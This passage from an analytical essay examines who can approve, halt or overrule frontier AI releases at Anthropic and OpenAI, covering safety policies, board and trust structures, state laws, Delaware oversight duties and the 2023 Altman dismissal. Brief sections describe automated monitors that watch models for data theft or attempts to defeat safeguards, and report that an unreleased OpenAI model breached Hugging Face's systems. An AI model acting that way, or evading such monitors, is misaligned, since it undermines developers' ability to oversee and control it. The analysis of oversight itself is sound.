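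The reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. Their organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they cannot have close personal ties to anyone there. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and may publish criticism of it, or of how Anthropic handled the review, as long as they reveal no confidential information.

Anthropic must arrange a review, even if the LTBT has not requested one, when the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the LTBT can each decide that the public version omits such information, and none of them can stop another from doing so. But Anthropic itself decides whether the model crosses the threshold, and the policy does not give the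 LTBT the power to decide this for the company.

A review can also come too late to affect a release. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the LTBT, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments may arrive more than five weeks after the directors see the report. Anthropic hopes reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the LTBT consider a report. Even then, the reviewers could warn people but not block a release.

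### When competitors pose the same risk

Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that a model adds less danger than it seems to, because other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway. If this argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the company's policy also requires the board and the LTBT to both explicitly approve the risk report. This is the only case in which the policy gives anyone outside management a veto over going ahead.

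This argument deserves extra scrutiny because it makes a release look less harmful. In the earlier voting example, requiring a unanimous vote was better than requiring a majority only if a bad release did more than about 48 times as much damage as a needless rejection. Suppose it does 100 times as much damage, but there is a 60 percent chance that a competitor will cause the same disaster anyway. The company's own release then adds an expected harm of only 40 times the damage of a needless rejection. That is below the threshold of 48, so the majority rule looks better. If every developer relaxes its procedure for this reason, each one's prediction about the others comes true.

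Anthropic, by contrast, adds two approvers. If the chief executive, the RSO, the board and the LTBT each reviewed independently, with the error rates used before, the extra approvals would reduce the share of unsafe models that get through from 4 percent to 0.16 percent. But all four would probably rely on the same risk report. If reports omit the dangerous behaviour of one unsafe model in ten, the extra approvals would reduce the share only from 11.7 percent to 6.7 percent.

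The policy does not explicitly assign the decision about whether competitors play a "major role" in the argument, but it makes the RSO responsible for judgment calls about its interpretation. The RSO may therefore decide whether a case needs approval from people who could overrule the RSO. Even when competitors play a smaller role, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with theirs if the company judges the risk from the industry as a whole to be high. A director who reads that comparison could object that competitors played a larger role in the argument than management admitted.

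### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise applied regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped it in the rewrite of 24 February 2026.

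Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

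Anthropic now makes three narrower commitments. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is controlling the risks well, it will match their overall level of protection, delaying until it can. If just one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

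None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a company would be most tempted to go ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three scenarios applies.

In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the dropped commitment among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). One can oppose the change without doubting Anthropic's motives. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, so a company that keeps it only while its competitors cooperate gives up most of the promise's value. A public promise may also pressure competitors to make one.

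The change also affects who has power inside the company. An RSO who found the safeguards inadequate could previously point to a commitment the company had already made, but now has to win an argument about the state of the industry, which the chief executive probably knows more about. The engineers at Morton Thiokol were in a similar position when they proposed a minimum launch temperature the day before the launch instead of months earlier.

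But the old rule was becoming harder to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. A promise to stop at a threshold cannot tightly bind a decision-maker who also judges whether the company has reached it. Anthropic had already begun to rely more on judgment in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It argued that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict.

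Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy explicitly states that the company can still pause whenever it chooses. But a pause now happens only if the chief executive and the RSO decide on one, whereas the old rule would have required them to explain why they were carrying on. The chief executive and the RSO propose any further changes to the policy, and these need the board's approval. The board must consult the LTBT first, but the LTBT has no veto.

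### Advice without a veto at OpenAI

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews models that may be capable enough to cause severe harm. Its members are leaders from different parts of the company. It receives one report on what a model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, another on the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones.

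The framework gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept the remaining risk and release a model against the SAG's advice. It can also decide without the SAG's participation, because the SAG has no power to "filibuster". In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, OpenAI has a single reviewer with advisers.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, so a chief executive could decline to reappoint anyone they found too cautious. The chair makes any final decisions for the SAG, so the group's advice could reflect one person's judgment even if most members disagreed. Under the framework, the SAG should also make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

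There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. A committee that can delay a launch by failing to meet could also delay an urgent restriction. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive can act at once if a released model turns out to be dangerous, and the SAG can fast-track its review of a report. OpenAI must also document the SAG's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would therefore leave a record that colleagues might see.

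The SAG has more power over what counts as dangerous. It approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and assesses whether a model has reached either of two danger thresholds, "High" or "Critical". These judgments can matter more than a recommendation at the end, because OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it releases a model found to have High capability.

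The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, oversees these decisions. It can review them and demand reports from management. The framework also allows the board to reverse a decision or impose a different one. But OpenAI does not need the board's approval before a release, and the framework sets no deadline for telling the SSC about one. Anthropic, by contrast, requires its executives to inform the board promptly after they approve a risk report.

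OpenAI also treats competition differently from Anthropic. If another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. This last condition makes OpenAI's rule stricter in substance than Anthropic's. But OpenAI's chief executive can decide that the conditions are met, while Anthropic would need to involve its board and the LTBT if an argument about competitors played a major role in its decision.

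### Internal models and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework covers some systems used only internally, including significant AI agents that substantially advance what AI can do. The safeguards it requires for internal use depend on the kind of danger. A model with High capability in cybersecurity needs protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. For High capability in biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires security controls during development, but it requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment.

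The strictest rule applies to models that reach the Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, for example, such a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This makes stopping the default, so no one has to persuade others to stop once a model crosses the threshold.

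Someone still has to recognise that the model has crossed it, and the framework does not name the person who must then stop the work. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable standards. The SAG makes recommendations on changes to the framework, as it does on other decisions, and leadership decides. The chief executive therefore has formal authority to decide whether to resume and to set the standard for resuming, though the board can reverse both decisions.

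OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way, shortly after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

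The August announcement included a new rule for stopping work. Automated monitors watch models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

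This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the shuttle investigators recommended. It also lets available staff pause the work without first finding the chief executive. But the announcement leaves open which team has the final say if the three disagree, and who can restart the work. The words "are expected to pause" also describe a duty more clearly than a protected power. A researcher might hesitate to stop an expensive training run if a senior colleague insisted that the alert was false.

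OpenAI then proposed a broader change in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Training would then need a reason to continue, rather than continuing by default. OpenAI was still developing a framework for these practices. The effect of the change will depend on whether someone other than the head of the training project has to approve the documentation.

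### A second framework for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI had left out of the categories it tracks under the Preparedness Framework.

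The new document changes what decision-makers must consider much more than it changes who they are. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with SB 53 and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks "for EU purposes". The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who approves a release, and under that framework the chief executive decides.

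OpenAI does not specify whether the Irish directors could refuse to release a model in Europe. If they could, they would have a veto that neither the SAG nor OpenAI's head of safety has. If they can only ask questions, the main benefit is that another group has a legal reason to read the risk assessment. The document also requires OpenAI to present important changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", but does not require either to approve them.

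OpenAI's written rules apply to some internal uses of models, but only for risks that arise when a model circumvents human oversight. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, wording that does not specify who approves it.

### How the rules compare

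Anthropic spreads approval slightly more widely than OpenAI, while OpenAI is clearer about what its board can do afterwards. Neither company requires a director's consent for an ordinary release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision-maker | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Veto outside management before a release | Board and LTBT, if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | None |
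| Power to reverse a decision | Not specified in the policy | Board |
| Coverage of internal deployment | Models with significantly greater risks than earlier ones; much of the review comes afterwards | Agents that substantially advance AI's capabilities; some safeguards apply before large-scale use |
| Named halt authority | None | None in the framework; since August 2026, three teams must pause work after certain unresolved alerts |
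| Approval of changes to the framework | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the SAG |

The row on changes may matter as much as the first. If a chief executive can both make the decision and rewrite the rule, they can change any rule that gets in the way. Anthropic's rules are better protected because changes require board approval, though this did not prevent the company from dropping the pause commitment.

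Anthropic's board may also be able to reverse decisions through its general authority over management. OpenAI's explicit rule still has some value, because a director who wants to reverse a release can cite it without first having to persuade colleagues that intervening is part of their job.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 and the European code both let the company choose who decides. The European code comes closer to requiring a halt, since its signatories may go ahead only if they judge a model's severe risks acceptable. OpenAI probably named the Irish directors because of the code's rule on assigning responsibility.

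New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for such reports. Faster reporting could lead a company to withdraw a dangerous model sooner, but only after an incident has occurred.

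Illinois will also become the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own approval procedure. That risk could give a safety officer more leverage to insist on the procedure, especially if the chief executive would have to explain the violation. But an annual audit will usually examine a release after it has happened.

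None of these duties requires a developer to have a person who can stop a release, whereas European medicines law requires a Qualified Person with that power. This may be partly because AI companies wrote their frameworks before legislators acted. According to GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The frameworks described how to assess risks but included no official whom the chief executive could not overrule. A developer whose chief executive alone decides every release could meet California's duty to explain its decision process by publishing that fact.

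## Who can remove the people who decide

Under the companies' written rules, OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on releasing a model, while Anthropic's chief executive shares that decision with one other officer. Whether either chief executive would be held accountable for a reckless decision depends on who can dismiss them. Company charters, securities filings and agreements with regulators set out who has that power.

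### Anthropic's five kinds of share

The public bought 1.127 billion Anthropic shares at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). The buyers got a claim on profits but very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

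| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
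| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder questions, including the election of three of the seven directors. Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' 50.1 percent by issuing more stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic but have no general vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

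The founders' company holds a single Class F share, and its seven members decide by majority how the share votes. Any four of them can therefore control the general vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Two of the members are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair. To control the vote, they need the support of two of the other five, who have built their careers at Anthropic, which the Amodeis run.

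If the founders cannot form a majority, their Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders back a candidate for director, three oppose her and one abstains, while Class A holders favour her by 60 to 40. The Class F votes also split 60 to 40, so the other shareholders in effect decide.

The Class F share disappears after the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. With exactly three left, two people could still control the general vote. Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that once the share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This slows down anyone trying to take over the board, whether they want to make the company safer or more reckless.

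### From the trust to the chief executive

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and ordinarily only the trust can remove those four. The founders therefore cannot undo a dismissal by replacing the board, as a controlling shareholder usually can.

Suppose Dario Amodei wanted to release a model called Heron and the trustees considered it dangerous. The trustees could not forbid the release because, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes, the S-1 denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. But they could raise their concerns with their four directors and replace any who would not act. Those four could then outvote the other three, block Heron and dismiss Amodei as chief executive. The founders could keep him on the board but could not give him his old job back.

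This takes several steps, so it suits a long-running disagreement better than a launch planned for next week. It also works only if all the trust's seats are full. The trust has had the right to four seats since February 2026, and it gained an actual majority in April when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps resigned from another of its seats, which was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

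That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over Heron, Amodei could have decided in favour of release. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion would have failed anyway. According to Zinner, the final prospectus also requires an additional approval for one of the trust's four seats, which could make that seat slower to fill.

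The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on the committee, so she can learn in advance who may join the trust, but the notice requirement doesn't let her block an appointment.

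Anthropic's founders also helped to select the first trustees. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the reliance on so few people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." If the founders chose people who share their concern about AI, the trust may protect that concern after the founders leave. But those trustees may find it hard to believe that the founders have become the danger.

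Four of the five trustee seats were occupied when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can choose capable directors without understanding neural networks, but they also need to notice when management has given those directors a misleading account of a model. They may depend on the outside reviews they can request under Anthropic's safety policy to do this.

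The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee cannot block a release by refusing to sign off on it, as a Qualified Person can in the pharmaceutical industry, where Narasimhan works. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

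### What it would take to overrule the trust

Without an outside check, a few trustees could run the board badly for years. The trust's original design gave that check to investors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the required supermajority of stockholders grows over time, as the company's technology becomes more powerful. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the listing, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

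In the version of Anthropic's charter in force in October, loops found no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. From this, loops concluded that any override provision must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

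Suppose the trust's four directors block Heron, the share price falls by a third, and investors want to get rid of the trust. Ordinary shareholders cannot do it alone, because the Class A shares together carry less than half of the general vote. Amazon and Google cannot help them. Four founders could commit the Class F share to the effort, but they would also need the employees' support.

How well this protects the trust depends on how many employees must agree. Under a hypothetical rule requiring half of the employees' votes, the founders would have to persuade about half the staff. If the rule required three-quarters, just over a quarter of the votes could save the trust. Employees are better placed than most shareholders to judge whether Heron is dangerous, but many own stock that would gain from its release, and all of them work for the founders seeking their votes.

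The founders' share also affects how a stockholder supermajority rule would work, if one still applied and counted general votes. Under a two-thirds rule, the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the Class A votes. Under an 85 percent rule, they would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes. Public stockholders could not reach any threshold above one half without the founders. The listing has therefore protected the trust much better from outside investors than from the founders.

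### The charge that the trust is powerless

In a 2024 blog post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a trust stockholders could override offered little protection, and that outsiders could not judge how much while Anthropic kept secret the size of the supermajority needed to override it. If a few large investors could reach that threshold, the trust would control the board only as long as those investors allowed it.

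The trust's power to elect a board majority answers part of this criticism, because directors can dismiss a chief executive. Amazon and Google can no longer use general votes against the trust, because they have none. According to loops, the trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives its directors time to object.

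The complaint about secrecy holds up better. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported four days before the S-1 that the trust could block important decisions but operated under undisclosed terms. loops also found references in the charter to an unpublished voting agreement, and thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it did, the trust's four votes would be less independent than they look.

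Even with a majority on paper, the trust's directors might not defy the founders. They work part-time, and their real authority over the chief executive depends on what he and his staff tell them. The best answer to Stein-Perlman would be a record of these directors outvoting the founders on something the founders cared about.

### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26 percent stake and the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The investors who own the rest cannot vote directors out. By comparison, Anthropic's trust can replace four of Anthropic's seven directors.

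Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance several interests, but on safety and security matters OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If delaying Heron would cost OpenAI $500 million, a director deciding whether Heron is safe to release may not count that loss as a reason to release it.

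This is a strong rule, but directors can get around it in good faith. They may not recognise that a decision is about safety. For example, a budget for computing power may not look like a safety decision, although it determines how many tests the safety staff can run. A director might also argue that the mission itself favours a quick release, because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. The rule excludes arguments based on profit, but it still allows optimistic arguments like this one.

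The agreement with California also gives legal force to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Stokel-Walker reports that the SSC can require changes to safety measures, or even halt a release, when a model already meets the company's own safety thresholds. The chief executive cannot simply overrule the SSC, as he can the Safety Advisory Group.

A release does not need the SSC's approval, so to stop one, the committee's members must learn about a problem, meet and agree to intervene before the launch. The SSC's explicit power to halt also applies to model releases. If the danger came from Heron's use inside OpenAI, the SSC could require changes to safety procedures, but management could more easily dispute whether that included shutting the model down.

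OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was weaker at first. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, its role was to make recommendations to the full board, and its four members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

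### The same people on both boards

The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but this power is less useful because almost everyone on the foundation's board also sits on the company's. If the company's board approved Heron and evidence later suggested that this was a mistake, most of the people who could replace the directors would first have to conclude that they themselves had failed.

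The overlap helps the foundation's directors know what the company is doing. A wholly separate board might get only occasional briefings and have to guess what management had left out. But shared directors also hear about sales and competitors every month. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thought the agreement offered stronger protections than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants.

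Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, the foundation added Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center and had advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is a full director of the foundation and a member of the SSC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation described his role there as a non-voting observer.

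As an observer, Christiano can hear the company's board discuss a release without voting on it, so he can later argue in the SSC for a halt without reversing a decision of his own. His expertise may matter as much as his independence, because a director who understands how evaluations fail can ask for evidence that a general business leader would not think to request. But one or two such people on the foundation's board cannot dismiss the company's directors without persuading its other members.

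The committee's effectiveness also depends on its resources. If its members rely on OpenAI's staff for every test and briefing, they are in a similar position to the shuttle programme's safety staff. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they do. Aprill pointed out that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed, because the law requires it to publish little. The number of staff who work only for the committee, and whether it can order tests that management opposes, would be better evidence of its effectiveness than its formal powers.

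The advantage of the agreements with the attorneys general over a safety framework is that OpenAI cannot rewrite them alone. But they may not be permanent. An expert interviewed by Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

### Founders at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

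Other large developers have no equivalent of the LTBT or the OpenAI Foundation. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls about 61 percent of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. In a company with 100 shares, someone who owned 14 ten-vote shares would have 62 percent of the votes if the other shares carried one vote each. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg over a dangerous model, he could replace them.

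Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, also has ten-vote shares. Its filings show that Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control just over half of the votes. Neither has been chief executive since 2019, so the chief executive does not have voting control and answers to the two shareholders who do. They could correct a reckless chief executive, but they could also remove a careful one who was losing to competitors. If the two disagreed, other shareholders could decide the outcome.

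Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Before the companies merged, he held about 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and 79 percent of its votes, according to its filings with the Federal Communications Commission. As at Meta, the chief executive could choose the directors.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who could dismiss the chief executive and make it last |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | LTBT (four); general vote, controlled by the founders (three) | The trust's four directors |
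| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, with the foundation's support |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, with the support of Page and Brin |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody, without his consent |
| SpaceX, before the merger with xAI | Musk | Nobody, without his consent |

Zuckerberg's and Musk's control depends on the shares they own, so they lose some votes if they sell enough shares. An Anthropic founder can give away 98 percent of their stock and keep the same say over the Class F share. Anthropic's founders therefore have a more secure hold on the general vote than Zuckerberg does, but they are less secure as executives because that vote does not elect most of the board.

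### When directors ignore a danger

Shareholders who cannot vote directors out may still be able to sue them. Delaware courts have recognised since the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Because carelessness is not enough, a plaintiff has to show that the directors either set up no real system for learning about serious risks or had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

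*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company had food safety managers and underwent government inspections. But its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and managers did not pass the warnings they received on to the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed, calling food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

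In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing after the two 737 MAX crashes. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss it regularly and received no routine reports on it from management. After the court allowed the main claim against the directors to go ahead, the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Both rulings held that the allegations, if true, were serious enough for the case to continue, which is further than most claims of this kind get. Neither ruling found the directors liable.

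Catastrophic risk seems as central to a frontier developer as listeria is to an ice cream company. A board that never asked about it would be taking a legal risk, and Anthropic's safety and risk committee and OpenAI's SSC help show that directors are paying attention. But the duty requires only that directors pay attention. If they read a frightening report on Heron, discussed it seriously and approved the release anyway, a court would usually defer to their judgment.

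In 2023, a Delaware court ruled in a case involving McDonald's that corporate officers also owe the duty of oversight, within their areas of responsibility. A chief safety officer who knew of a grave danger and deliberately kept it from the board could therefore be sued. This gives the officer a reason to report bad news to the board even if the chief executive disapproves.

People harmed by a model cannot use these rules unless they are shareholders, and any damages normally go to the company. Delaware also limits who can sue over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance different interests. At a listed company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which for Anthropic is about 24,100 shares at the offering price. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's duty of oversight does not govern its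 directors.

### Who should be able to overrule a founder?

Supporters of founder control argue that caution costs money and that shareholders who can dismiss a careful chief executive may do so. According to Zinner, Anthropic has about $900 billion in contractual commitments, mostly for computing, and $70.7 billion of that total falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. If holding Heron back for six months lost Anthropic a large customer, an ordinary board could come under heavy pressure to release it. The founders' share prevents investors from filling three board seats with people who would push for release, and the trust protects the other four.

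The founders' finances may make it easier for them to accept delays. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offering price. If a delay cut the share price by 10 percent, a founder would lose $2 billion before giving any shares away. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent, after which the same fall would cost them only about $400 million, and they would still have the same vote.

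Investors do not seem to suffer from weak voting rights. According to Lichtenberg, Jay Ritter of the University of Florida found that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because the most promising companies can demand the most favourable terms from investors. The comparison also covers only shareholder returns, so it does not show whether founders used their freedom to make products safer.

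Voting control also does little to protect a company from its creditors and suppliers. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. But a company with bills this large needs revenue, whoever controls its votes, and Mowshowitz thought the S-1 played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

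Founder control makes a founder hard to remove even when the founder is wrong. A founder may become overconfident, fall out with the safety staff, or decide that winning the race is the safest course. Outside investors do not reliably protect the public, but they sometimes notice incompetence or dishonesty, and a controlling founder can ignore them. This is more worrying because Adams and colleagues found extreme results at founder-led companies, and the worst result at an AI developer could harm millions of people.

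A body that can overrule the founder but doesn't answer to investors would address much of this objection while keeping the protection from shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to build one. Its members would need independent information and enough time to use it, and the chief executive should not be able to choose or remove them. They would also need to be ready for a dismissal to provoke a backlash, because staff may threaten to leave and investors may threaten to withdraw their money even if the charter permits the dismissal.

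## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's board faced a backlash after it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and shareholders could not vote its members out. Five days later, Altman was to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

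Much of the evidence about those days is sworn testimony from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company and Altman in 2024 over its shift towards profit. Most of the people involved testified, some in court in spring 2026 and others in pretrial depositions.

### Safety approvals before the dismissal

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that reviewed new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the DSB's prior approval. Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the test had used an OpenAI model. In June 2024, it confirmed that the test had used one and said the DSB had approved the test afterwards.

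Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the India test, and that they heard of it from an employee in a hallway. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors that winter that the DSB had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the DSB had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Since Microsoft ran the test, it reflects badly on Altman mainly because he did not tell the directors about it. The test also showed that the DSB's approval meant little if a partner with its own copy of a model could go ahead without it.

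A later dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. She said this was false and that Altman's account did not match that of Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

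Musk's lawyers went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. A false statement about legal advice would not prove that. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time, testified that he did not know whether the model went through the DSB. David Schizer, a governance expert Musk's lawyers hired, said that if their contention was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

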